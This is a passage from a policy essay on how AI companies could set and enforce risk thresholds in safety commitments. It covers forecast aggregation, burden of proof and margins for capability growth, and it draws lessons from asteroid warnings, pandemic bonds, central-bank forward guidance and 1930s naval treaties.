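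The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

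Those last two figures put e at roughly 68%, because the safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points out of 1.25. If each life is worth $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion, and safeguards costing $5 billion a year would be worthwhile at any annual risk above about 0.74%. The experts' 1.25% is well above that. But no single company can achieve the whole 68% reduction, because much of it depends on other companies and on the law. If one company's safeguards accounted for a tenth of the reduction and still cost $5 billion a year, its threshold would be about 7.4%, and the forecast risk of 1.25% would be too low to justify them.

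Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. A company that had promised to add safeguards once experts considered this ability imminent would have added them years late.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a later experiment. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three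 core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

AI had therefore passed a hard written test years ahead of the forecasts, but gave novices no measurable help in the lab. A trigger based on the virology test would have taken effect in April 2025, but one based on the trial would not have taken effect.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a different result in a repeat of the trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A company with a threshold of 0.7% could therefore promise to act if a quarter of the novices in a repeat trial succeed with AI's help, which would be much easier to verify than a forecast.

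Forecasters may not stand by such conditional estimates once the condition is met, though. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. In the later survey, conducted after AI had done so, the median was still 0.3%. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, if a commitment had relied on the 1.5% estimate without updating it, its risk figure would have been five times the later median.

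### The burden of proof

Companies are often unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability, so a commitment needs a rule for that situation. The commitment can apply only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, or it can apply until someone has ruled the danger out.

The choice between "shown to be dangerous" and "cannot be ruled out" can matter more than the threshold itself. Suppose that a model with a certain ability would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, as in the experts' move from 0.3% to 1.5%. If "shown to be dangerous" means being 95% confident that the model has the ability, the company acts only when the expected added risk reaches 1.14 points. If "cannot be ruled out" means that a 5% chance is enough, the company acts at 0.06 points, an effective threshold 19 times lower.

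The appropriate burden of proof depends on the cost of acting. With the 1% threshold from the $5 billion example, the company should act once it is about 83% confident that the model has the ability (1 divided by 1.2). If equally effective safeguards cost only $250 million, the threshold falls to 0.05% and about 4% confidence is enough. So a "cannot be ruled out" standard suits cheap safeguards, and something closer to proof suits a long and expensive halt.

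Anthropic applied the "cannot be ruled out" standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic said its policy required these protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had made neither determination for Opus 4. Anthropic later wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

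The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous information about such weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, among them preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and occasionally block legitimate questions. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold after all.

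By Anthropic's own summary of its policy, the protections were compulsory until it had ruled out the danger, although it called the decision proactive. Outsiders can easily check compliance with such a rule, because they only need to see whether the company has published a finding that clears its model. The rule also gives the company a reason to run better tests, since it can only avoid the safeguards by producing evidence. (OpenAI has likewise given a model its "High" rating for cybersecurity as a precaution.) But adding classifiers is much cheaper than withholding a model, so the episode is only weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the same burden of proof required it to withhold one.

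The rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which the company has updated many times, also had a threshold for AI that can do AI research. In February 2026 the company found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. People can dispute whether a model is "clearly more capable", but that is easier to judge than whether AI can do a researcher's job.

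The word "confidently" is also vague. A company could call itself confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability whether it is 80% or 99% sure. Stating the required probability would make the choice of threshold explicit, but the company would still estimate the probability itself unless someone else did.

### Combining forecasts

If several people estimate the risk, the commitment needs a rule for combining their estimates into one number. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 4%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 30%, and the threshold is 10%. The company would have to act if the rule used the mean, which is 12%, but not if it used the median, which is 8%.

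A third method pools the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 4% becomes about 0.042 and 30% becomes about 0.429. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives pooled odds of about 0.106. The corresponding probability is 0.106 / 1.106, or about 9.6%, which is just under the threshold.

Each method has reasonable arguments for it. If one of the five forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be that person, the chance of a disaster is exactly the mean of their probabilities, which suits a threshold derived from average costs and losses. Pooled odds respond more sensibly to new evidence. If all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too, so, unlike with a mean of probabilities, it makes no difference whether they update before or after pooling.

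The median works as a majority vote. With five forecasters, it is above 10% exactly when at least three of them think the risk is above 10%. It ignores how worried the minority is, but this also makes it hard for one extreme forecaster to manipulate:

| Rule | Original result | If the 30% forecaster reports 99% | If the 4% forecaster reports 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
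| Median | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Pooled odds | 9.6% | 24.0% | 3.1% |

Pooled odds are a poor choice if the company appoints even one of the forecasters. A single report of 0.01% takes the result from just below the threshold to less than a third of it, and a report of exactly zero makes the result zero whatever the other four report. The mean is less affected by a low report, but a high one can push it up. The median is vulnerable near the threshold, since any one of the three lower forecasters could push it over by moving to 11%.

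A median is therefore probably the safest choice when forecasters have a stake in the result, but the drafter should allow for its tendency to give lower numbers. When most forecasts of a rare disaster are close to zero and a few are much higher, the high ones raise the mean but not the median. A company that switches from a mean to a median while keeping the same threshold weakens its commitment.

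Real forecasts can be much further apart than the five in the example. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed noticeably after participants saw the results of the trial and each other's forecasts. A commitment should therefore specify in advance whether it uses estimates made before or after forecasters see such information. The later estimates draw on more information, but people may also have changed them simply to match the group.

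The choice of forecasters can matter as much as the formula for combining their forecasts. For the novices with AI, the median superforecaster predicted a success rate of 16% and the median virologist 40%, while the actual rate was 5.2%. The groups were small and the differences uncertain, so this is only a weak reason to exclude virologists. Paying forecasters for accuracy may improve the individual estimates, but the drafter still has to choose how to combine them. The drafter should do so before anyone submits a forecast, because afterwards everyone will know which rule gives the answer they want.

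### A margin for delay

AI can improve a lot while people decide whether the threshold has been reached. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this improvement with the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent should complete half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

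If an adjudicator takes 90 days (about 2.96 months) to reach a decision, the horizon at the end of that period will be

27 × 2^(2.96 / 3.6) ≈ 48 hours

So a company that needs to act before models reach 48 hours has to start the process when they reach 27 hours. As of August 2026, METR also usually needed at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon. Adding two weeks to the 90 days would let the horizon grow from 27 hours to about 52 by the end of the process.

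Errors in measuring the horizon matter more than errors in the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. A 10% change would put the horizon after 90 days between 45 and 51 hours. The horizons were less certain because METR rates a task's difficulty by timing people on it. If those people were faster or slower than average by the typical difference between individuals, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To cover both the delay and an error of that size, a company worried about a 48-hour horizon would have to set its trigger at about 12 hours.

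*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how wide the uncertainty can be. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, more than twice the figure for the best model in January, and Cotra already thought the prediction was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a commitment had set its threshold at 24 hours, the company could have cited this result to argue that the model was far below the threshold, and a critic could have cited it to argue that the model might be at nearly three times the threshold. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original prediction, but the comparison is loose because METR used new and harder tasks.

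A threshold also has to lie within the range that the test can measure. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A company with a 27-hour threshold could not have applied it reliably until METR built new tasks.

Anthropic has already had trouble with such a margin. The first version of its policy included a buffer meant to allow a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. At the same time, it lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples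 in six.

The drawback of a wide margin is that a company that acts at 12 hours may be stopping a model that is nowhere near dangerous. A drafter can reduce the part of the margin that covers delay by requiring the company to hold its model back until the adjudicator decides. That keeps the model from becoming more capable in the meantime, though competitors' models still can.

### An asteroid and a pandemic

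Two triggers from outside AI show how much the choice of threshold can affect whether people accept a commitment. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies set up on the United Nations' recommendation, issues a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 meters across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It issued its first such warning on January 29, 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3% and stated that this could rise to "a couple tens of percent" but was more likely to fall back below 1%.

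The probability reached 3.1% on February 18, but IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), issued on February 24, put it at 0.004%. A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. As astronomers narrow down its possible paths, the ones that hit Earth make up a growing share of those that remain, until astronomers can rule them out too.

Nobody seems to have seriously disputed that the trigger had been met. According to IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), three centers in the United States and Europe calculated the probability and compared their results to find the sources of any differences. Nobody stood to lose billions if the probability was above 1%, and arguing about the forecast could not change the asteroid's path. The rule also required very little. The network informed the UN's space office, which passed the warning on to governments. Under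 the threshold formula, an action that takes almost no money or effort is worth taking at a low probability.

More expensive actions had stricter conditions. The agreed threshold for starting to plan on the ground was a 10% probability of impact, and the space agencies' mission-planning group decided it was too early to act. That group also requires a minimum size of 50 meters, according to IFLScience, and astronomers could only place the asteroid between 40 and 90 meters. If the probability had kept rising, the size might have been harder to agree on than the odds. In early February, the network had also agreed to issue its next notice if the probability went above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

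The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a much stricter trigger. The bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to raise money for poor countries facing epidemics. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a list of conditions. For a coronavirus, at least twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, deaths had to reach set levels in more than one country, and cases had to still be increasing. COVID-19 met the conditions at the end of March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, when there were more than 700,000 confirmed cases worldwide. The bonds and related contracts then released about $196 million.

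Critics, notably the former World Bank economist Olga Jonas, had complained about the conditions even before COVID-19. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country.

The bonds were easy to enforce. Investors needed conditions that nobody could manipulate, and official case and death counts worked reasonably well. But all the conditions measured harm that had already happened, so the bonds in effect could not pay out until the harm was certain. If paying $196 million early could have averted even 1% of a $1 trillion loss, it would have been worth doing when the probability of that loss was about 2%.

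Unlike the asteroid network, an AI company choosing a threshold has billions of dollars at stake and can influence the evidence. It can still use two thresholds, as the network does. A 1% estimate might require the company to notify the government and begin adding safeguards, and a 10% estimate might require it to stop. The company would have less reason to dispute a finding that the lower threshold had been met, and outside experts would already be examining the model if the estimate kept rising.

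## Stating what a crossed threshold requires: the record of central banks

A company can choose a good trigger and a sensible threshold and still leave open what it must do once it crosses that threshold. Central banks have faced this problem repeatedly since the 2008 financial crisis. They have used forward guidance to publish the conditions, often based on forecasts, under which they would change interest rates, and their later decisions are public.

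### Why a bank promises future interest rates

A central bank normally fights a recession by cutting its short-term interest rate. Once the rate is close to zero, the bank can't cut much further, but it can still change what lenders expect future rates to be. The rate on a two-year loan is roughly the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over those two years. If they expect 0% this year and 2% next year, the two-year rate will be about 1%. If the bank convinces them that it will keep the short-term rate at 0% next year too, the two-year rate falls today.

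Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguished two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, only forecasts the economy and what the bank will probably do about it. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, commits the bank to a course of action. An Odyssean promise stimulates the economy because the bank offers lower rates than it would otherwise choose. But it is time-inconsistent, like the promise never to pay for flood defenses, and central bankers have only their reputation for accuracy and honesty to hold them to it.

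People often can't tell which kind of guidance they are getting. In January 2012 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) said it expected exceptionally low rates until "late 2014", which could have been a promise or just a prediction that the economy would stay weak. Although Evans himself took part in the Fed's rate-setting meetings, the paper used public data to study such questions. When the Fed surprised markets before the crisis by signaling higher future rates, professional forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts. A pure change of policy should have had the opposite effect, because higher rates slow hiring. The forecasters apparently treated the guidance at least partly as a forecast, inferring that the Fed knew something good about the economy.

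An AI company's policy can be ambiguous in the same way. A company that writes "we expect to pause if a model reaches this level" has made a Delphic statement, so if a model reaches that level and the company does not pause, it has only mispredicted its own behavior.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the dates in its interest-rate guidance with economic conditions. It anticipated keeping its rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed "well anchored". Government statisticians produced the unemployment figure, but the Fed's committee judged the two inflation conditions itself. The announcement did not specify whose inflation projection counted.

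In projections published at the same time, most of the committee expected unemployment of 6.8% to 7.3% in 2014 and 6.0% to 6.6% in 2015 (Federal Reserve, 2012). Thirteen of the 19 participants thought the first rate increase should come in 2015.

Unemployment fell faster than that, and the Fed began to play down the number. In December 2013 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, described the figures as "thresholds, not triggers", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013). Crossing one would not automatically raise rates, and would only make it appropriate for the committee to consider whether the wider economy justified an increase. Bernanke now expected to hold the rate near zero until "well past" when unemployment fell below 6.5%. A reporter asked why the Fed didn't just pick another number. Bernanke answered that the committee also wanted to look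 at hiring, resignations, vacancies, long-term unemployment and wages, which it could not reduce to an unemployment rate.

The Federal Reserve (2014) updated its guidance in March 2014, with unemployment approaching 6.5%, and said that its policy intentions had not changed. Unemployment fell below the threshold in April, and the first rate increase came about 20 months later, in December 2015. The 13 participants had correctly predicted the year of the increase, although the committee had been wrong about unemployment.

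The Fed kept its word, since it had only promised low rates "at least as long as" the conditions held, but anyone who had read 6.5% as the point at which rates would go up was badly wrong. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Odyssean guidance helped the economy from about the end of 2011, although following a policy rule would have worked better in the first years after the crisis.

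### The Bank of England's 7%

The Bank of England wrote a more careful version in August 2013. It intended not to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains that the rate-setting committee chose unemployment because statisticians seldom revise it much, it is less volatile than some alternatives, and the public understands it. The committee also wrote three exceptions, which it called knockouts, any one of which would end the guidance early.

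| Condition | Who judged it | Position in August 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment falls to 7% | Official statisticians | As likely to happen before the end of the forecast period in 2016 as after it |
| Exception 1: inflation 18 to 24 months ahead is more likely than not to be at least 2.5% | The rate-setting committee | Probability below 50% |
| Exception 2: medium-term inflation expectations are no longer "sufficiently well anchored" | The rate-setting committee, using surveys and market prices | Not breached |
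| Exception 3: low rates significantly threaten financial stability, and regulators cannot contain the threat | The Bank's separate Financial Policy Committee | Not breached |

The forecasts in the table come from the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013). The second exception, which relied on outside measures of expectations, was there partly to catch mistakes in the first. The committee's inflation forecast depended on its own estimate of the economy's spare capacity, so if that estimate was wrong, the forecast would give no warning.

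For the third, the Financial Policy Committee would first tell the rate-setters privately, and the Bank would publish the finding by the time it released the minutes of their next meeting. Having a separate committee make the finding was useful, but the separation was incomplete because the Bank's governor chaired both committees. Individual rate-setters could also decide that one of the inflation exceptions applied, and vote accordingly, even if their colleagues disagreed.

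None of the exceptions mattered. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014, six months after the announcement. The Bank had warned that the timing depended on productivity, because companies need fewer new workers when their existing workers produce more. Productivity barely improved, and almost half a million more people found work. Outside forecasters predicted the timing no better. The Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) record that economists in a Reuters survey had just brought forward their estimate of when unemployment would reach 7%, to February 2015.

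By then the rate-setters had agreed that they "saw no immediate need" to raise rates even if unemployment soon reached 7%, as Central Banking's *Vaguer guidance in vogue as unemployment continues to confound* reported. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) then set out new guidance. The committee wanted to use up the remaining spare capacity, which it put at 1% to 1.5% of GDP, over two to three years. It expected any rate increases to be gradual and to stop well short of the old 5% average. Staff had also lowered their estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5%, so the 7% threshold was further above that rate than it had seemed when the committee chose it.

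In May the Bank of England (2014) noted that the August guidance had "ceased to apply". It did not raise its rate above 0.5% until August 2018, four and a half years after unemployment crossed the threshold. The Bank had never promised to raise the rate when unemployment reached 7%, which it described from the beginning as a threshold and not a trigger. Still, Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* fairly criticised the policy for making a complex decision look simple and for leaving out what would happen after the first increase.

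### The Federal Reserve's 2020 conditions

In September 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) again tied its near-zero rate to conditions, this time without an unemployment figure. It expected to hold the rate until the labor market was consistent with the committee's "assessments of maximum employment", inflation had risen to 2%, and inflation was on track to moderately exceed 2% for some time. The committee could also change course if unspecified "risks" emerged that could impede its goals.

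The Federal Reserve has since released its transcript of the meeting, which shows how differently the participants understood what they were agreeing to. A staff economist described the guidance as "an expectation, not a promise". Michelle Bowman hoped the public would see that it was not a commitment. But Lael Brainard argued that the committee had to be willing to make commitments about future rates, and Esther George thought the wording was just short of a firm promise.

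Patrick Harker was worried that the guidance joined its employment and inflation conditions with "and". Read strictly, this meant that the Fed would do nothing if inflation went well past 2% before employment had fully recovered. Harker didn't believe the committee would behave that way and suggested changing "and" to "or". Thomas Barkin added that nobody can observe maximum employment, which makes it a difficult trigger to use.

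Eric Rosengren proposed three tests for guidance: it should describe something the Fed can and will do, be clear enough to hold the Fed accountable, and make clear the conditions for removing it. The draft did badly on those tests because readers could find support for an unconditional promise in one paragraph and for flexibility in the next. Robert Kaplan feared that the exception would be useless because invoking it would damage the Fed's credibility so much that the committee would hesitate to do so.

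Randal Quarles described how the guidance could go wrong. If a vaccine arrived in 2021 while the government was providing a large stimulus, demand could rise faster than supply and push prices up. He voted for the guidance anyway, relying on its exceptions. Kaplan voted against it because he thought it was too rigid, and Neel Kashkari because he thought it was too weak.

The Fed was forecasting no rate increase before 2024, as the headline of *Fed keeps rates steady, signals no hikes through 2023* indicates. The outcome was close to Quarles's scenario. By November 2021 consumer prices were 6.8% higher than a year earlier. In December the Fed acknowledged that inflation had been above 2% for some time, but said it still expected to hold its rate until the labor market reached maximum employment. Unemployment was 4.2%. Harker had worried about this situation. The Fed did not raise its rate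 until March 2022, after annual inflation had reached 7.9%.

### The European Central Bank's forecast condition

The European Central Bank (ECB) came closest to using a pure forecast trigger. In July 2021 it said it expected to keep rates at or below their current level until it forecast that inflation would reach 2% "well ahead of the end of our projection horizon" and stay there for the rest of that horizon. ECB staff make the projections, which look two to three years ahead. The ECB also wanted enough progress in underlying inflation, a measure that leaves out volatile prices, to suggest that inflation would settle at 2%.

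The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, told reporters that "well ahead" meant roughly halfway through the projection period (GlobalCapital, *Lagarde is right it is too early to talk about ending PEPP*). She also stressed that the decision belonged to the bank's Governing Council "in its judgement" and was not a mechanical reading of any projection (*Lagarde comments at ECB press conference*). The council was not unanimous about the new guidance. A rate increase seemed far away at the time, because the staff expected inflation of only 1.4% in 2023 (BusinessLIVE, *ECB revises forward guidance in line with strategy change*, 2021).

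By November 2021 inflation in the euro area was 4.9%, but the staff's December projections showed it falling back to 1.8% in both 2023 and 2024, which left the condition unmet. In June 2022 the staff raised those projections to 3.5% for 2023 and 2.1% for 2024, an increase of just 0.3 percentage points for 2024. The Governing Council declared its conditions satisfied and raised rates in July, by which time inflation had passed 8%. Inflation in 2023 turned out to be 5.4%, three times the December forecast.

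The requirement on underlying inflation was a sensible safeguard against the ECB raising rates too early because a projection was too high, but it could not make the ECB act when the projection was too low. The same problem would arise if an AI company promised to stop only when forecasters expect danger and tests have already confirmed it.

### Whether the guidance delayed action

The Fed's December 2021 announcement is the best evidence that its guidance delayed the rise in interest rates. The committee considered the inflation conditions met and gave employment as the remaining reason to wait. In 2023 the economists Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, argued that the guidance had contributed to the delay.

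The defense is that the Fed would have waited to raise rates anyway. Most officials and outside forecasters thought the inflation would pass, so the Fed had little reason to raise rates, whatever it had promised. The Bank of England had made no promise to let inflation overshoot, and it started raising rates only three months before the Fed. By December 2021 the Fed was also winding down its bond purchases and expected to raise rates in 2022, so markets were already pushing up borrowing costs.

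The guidance probably added some months to a delay that came mainly from the forecasts. Their effects are hard to separate, because a committee that has promised to wait for a condition has a reason to believe reassuring forecasts.

The guidance also suited the previous recovery better than the new one. Kashkari calculated that if the Fed had adopted it in 2012, the first rate increase would have come in January 2017 instead of December 2015, which he considered an improvement. Quarles agreed that it would work well in a slow recovery like that of 2010 to 2016. A drafter should also test a clause against events unlike the most recent ones, especially those in which one condition is met long before the other.

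Both banks later moved away from such promises. When the Fed revised its strategy in August 2025, it dropped its plan to follow periods of low inflation by aiming above 2%, and its chair, Jerome Powell, said that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant. The ECB repeated throughout 2025 that it was not committing in advance to any particular path for rates. A central bank can do without such promises in normal times because it can change its rate at the next meeting.

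### The required action

Under forward guidance, central banks began holding rates down on the day they announced the policy. The unemployment figure was a release condition, indicating only when the promise might end. By contrast, an AI company usually promises to begin something, such as pausing development or adding safeguards, when a model reaches a threshold.

The wording "a threshold, not a trigger" is fairly harmless when the threshold ends a commitment. A bank that only reconsiders at 7% has already kept its promise, and both banks held rates down for longer than they had to. If an AI company uses the same wording for a threshold that starts its obligation, it has promised nothing, because it can carry on until the threshold is crossed and then reconsider and still carry on.

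So the first steps of a commitment should take effect automatically. The company should specify what it will stop or add, how many days it has to do so, and what an outsider could inspect to confirm this. A review can still be useful at a lower threshold, where the evidence is weaker, but the company should have to publish its conclusion by a fixed date, and the stronger measure should apply if it doesn't. Otherwise it can keep the review open indefinitely.

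### Exception clauses

Some exceptions are reasonable, and a company that refuses to write any may end up abandoning the whole promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The Bank of England's exceptions are a better model than the Fed's because each described a particular danger, the public knew who would judge it, and the Bank used evidence from outside its own forecast. In 2020 several Fed participants wanted to discuss similar clauses, but the committee adopted a single sentence about "risks".

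An AI company would be most tempted by an exception for when a competitor is about to build something equally dangerous. As with the stop-and-assist clause, the company would be forecasting a secretive rival's progress, but here it would gain from concluding that the rival is close. If the drafter allows this exception at all, someone other than the company's management should decide whether it applies and publish the finding.

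The drafter also has to settle what happens after an exception applies. If one of the Bank of England's exceptions, called knockouts, applied, the guidance would end and the committee would choose whatever rate it thought best. That is acceptable for a bank with a legal duty to control inflation. A company has no comparable duty, so an exception should suspend the promise only while the stated circumstances last, and should leave less burdensome safeguards in place.

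### Release conditions

The Fed's bond purchases had a vague release condition that worked tolerably well. In September 2012 the Fed said it would keep buying until the outlook for the labor market had improved "substantially", a word it did not define. In December 2013 Bernanke said the committee was comfortable that it had met this test or was well on the way, and it reduced its purchases from $85 billion a month to $75 billion. It planned further small cuts but could skip one if the economy was weaker than expected. Because each step was small and reversible, misjudging whether the improvement was substantial would have done little harm.

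The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a similarly vague release condition for a much less reversible decision. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on building superintelligence. They would lift it only once there was both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

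By Rosengren's standards, the statement does a poor job of defining when the ban should be lifted. It does not specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or who would ask them. A company that wanted the ban lifted could hold a conference of sympathetic researchers to claim consensus, and an opponent could cite any prominent dissenter to deny it. The scientific condition is also a forecast about how safely people will build something that does not yet exist. Public buy-in is easier to measure with a poll, but the result would depend on the question's wording and the country polled.

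The "and" matters here too, because under the statement the ban would continue if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe but the public remained opposed, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, such as jobs. The signatories presumably intend that. But a legislature adopting the statement should make that choice deliberately, because the Fed's committee left the same point unresolved and had to deal with the consequences.

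The statement can be defended as a public appeal of about thirty words, not a draft law. Its default also suits its signatories, because the prohibition stays unless someone can establish that a consensus exists. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has the reverse default. The vagueness therefore favors caution, at least at first, but a government under pressure to lift the ban could later simply announce that the scientists now agree.

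A legislature could make the scientific condition verifiable by letting a panel's vote decide whether it has been met, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did for the arrival of AGI. The law could name the panel before anyone knows its answer and require, for example, 80% agreement in two surveys a year apart, though any such figure is arbitrary. It could then require a vote of the legislature instead of a poll.

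### Where the comparison fails

Central banks have official statistics such as the unemployment rate, which a separate government agency publishes every month by a method that hardly changes. No agency publishes a monthly figure for how dangerous an AI model is. Even with good statistics, the banks misjudged how soon unemployment would fall and then found that the unemployment rate was not quite what they wanted to measure.

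Central banks also get frequent feedback. The Fed's committee normally meets eight times a year, and traders bet on each decision, so the public has many chances to learn how it behaves. Campbell, Evans and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2007 a simple rule matched the rates people expected from the Fed a year ahead, with a typical gap of 0.09 percentage points. A company that promises to stop before building a catastrophic model may face that decision only once, leaving the public no earlier decisions to learn from.

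The most important difference between central banks and AI companies is what they lose by breaking a commitment. Forward guidance works only if people believe it, so a central bank that breaks its word weakens a tool it will need in the next recession. Several participants at the 2020 meeting worried about this. An AI company also values its reputation, but its models work just as well if nobody believes its safety policy, so it can explain away a threshold and keep both the model and the revenue.

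## Deciding who may declare the trigger met: the record of treaties

A central bank decides for itself whether the conditions in its guidance hold. A government that signs a treaty usually wants the same freedom, but it also wants to stop the other parties from abusing theirs, and there is rarely a court that all of them will obey. Governments have handled this problem in different ways. Under a 1936 naval treaty, each party judged for itself whether a rival's ships justified breaking the limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped the size of nuclear tests without agreeing on how to measure them. In 2015 the UN Security Council let a single government bring back sanctions on Iran by filing a complaint, unless the Council voted to prevent it.

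### Battleships: each government judges for itself

In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed in London that no new battleship would exceed 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the talks in January and was not bound by the limit, so the three powers added an exception that became known as the escalator clause. Article 25 in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it applied if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship over the limits. Each party could then exceed the limits to the extent that "he considers such departures necessary" for national security. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because each party decides for itself whether the condition is met.

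Article 25 was only partly self-judging. Whether Japan was building an oversized ship was a question of fact, and the text let each party judge only how to respond. A World Trade Organization panel made a similar distinction in 2019, after Ukraine challenged trade restrictions that Russia defended under a security exception. The panel decided that it could check whether there was an emergency, but left the choice of measures largely to Russia, provided Russia acted in good faith. The 1936 treaty had no such panel, so in practice each government also decided for itself what Japan was building.

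The treaty did slow the parties down. A government that wanted to exceed the limits had to notify the others, stating exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult to try to keep any increase small. After three months each of them could go ahead, unless they had agreed otherwise.

The limit on gun size was easier to apply than the tonnage clause, which depended on what Japan was doing in secret. The limit was 14 inches, but would rise to 16 if any party to the earlier Washington naval treaty had not accepted it by April 1, 1937. Japan refused on March 27, according to a list of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trials on Cultural Japan, so the limit rose without anyone having to estimate anything.

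By early 1938 there were rumors of very large Japanese battleships. A member of the British Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported that the three governments had heard of 46,000. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, spoke of "persistent and cumulative reports", according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (1938). On February 5 the governments sent Japan separate but similar notes asking about its plans. The British note warned that Britain would invoke the escalator clause unless Japan disclosed them, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. Japan refused a week later. The governments still had no proof, but they treated the refusal as enough reason to proceed.

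They invoked the clause at the end of March and negotiated for three months. The United States seems to have made up its mind before the talks began. A February news report, Papers Past's *Details Refused*, predicted that it would build bigger ships whatever the others concluded. On June 30 the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard (1938), Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower limit but that this was the lowest they could agree on. Britain would keep to 40,000 tons for now, and hoped the other European navies would too.

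Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons, with guns of just over 18 inches. The estimates of 43,000 and 46,000 tons were therefore about 30% too low. The rumors were still right that Japan had exceeded 35,000 tons, but the error affected the response, because the new limit was 19,000 tons short of the ship it was supposed to match.

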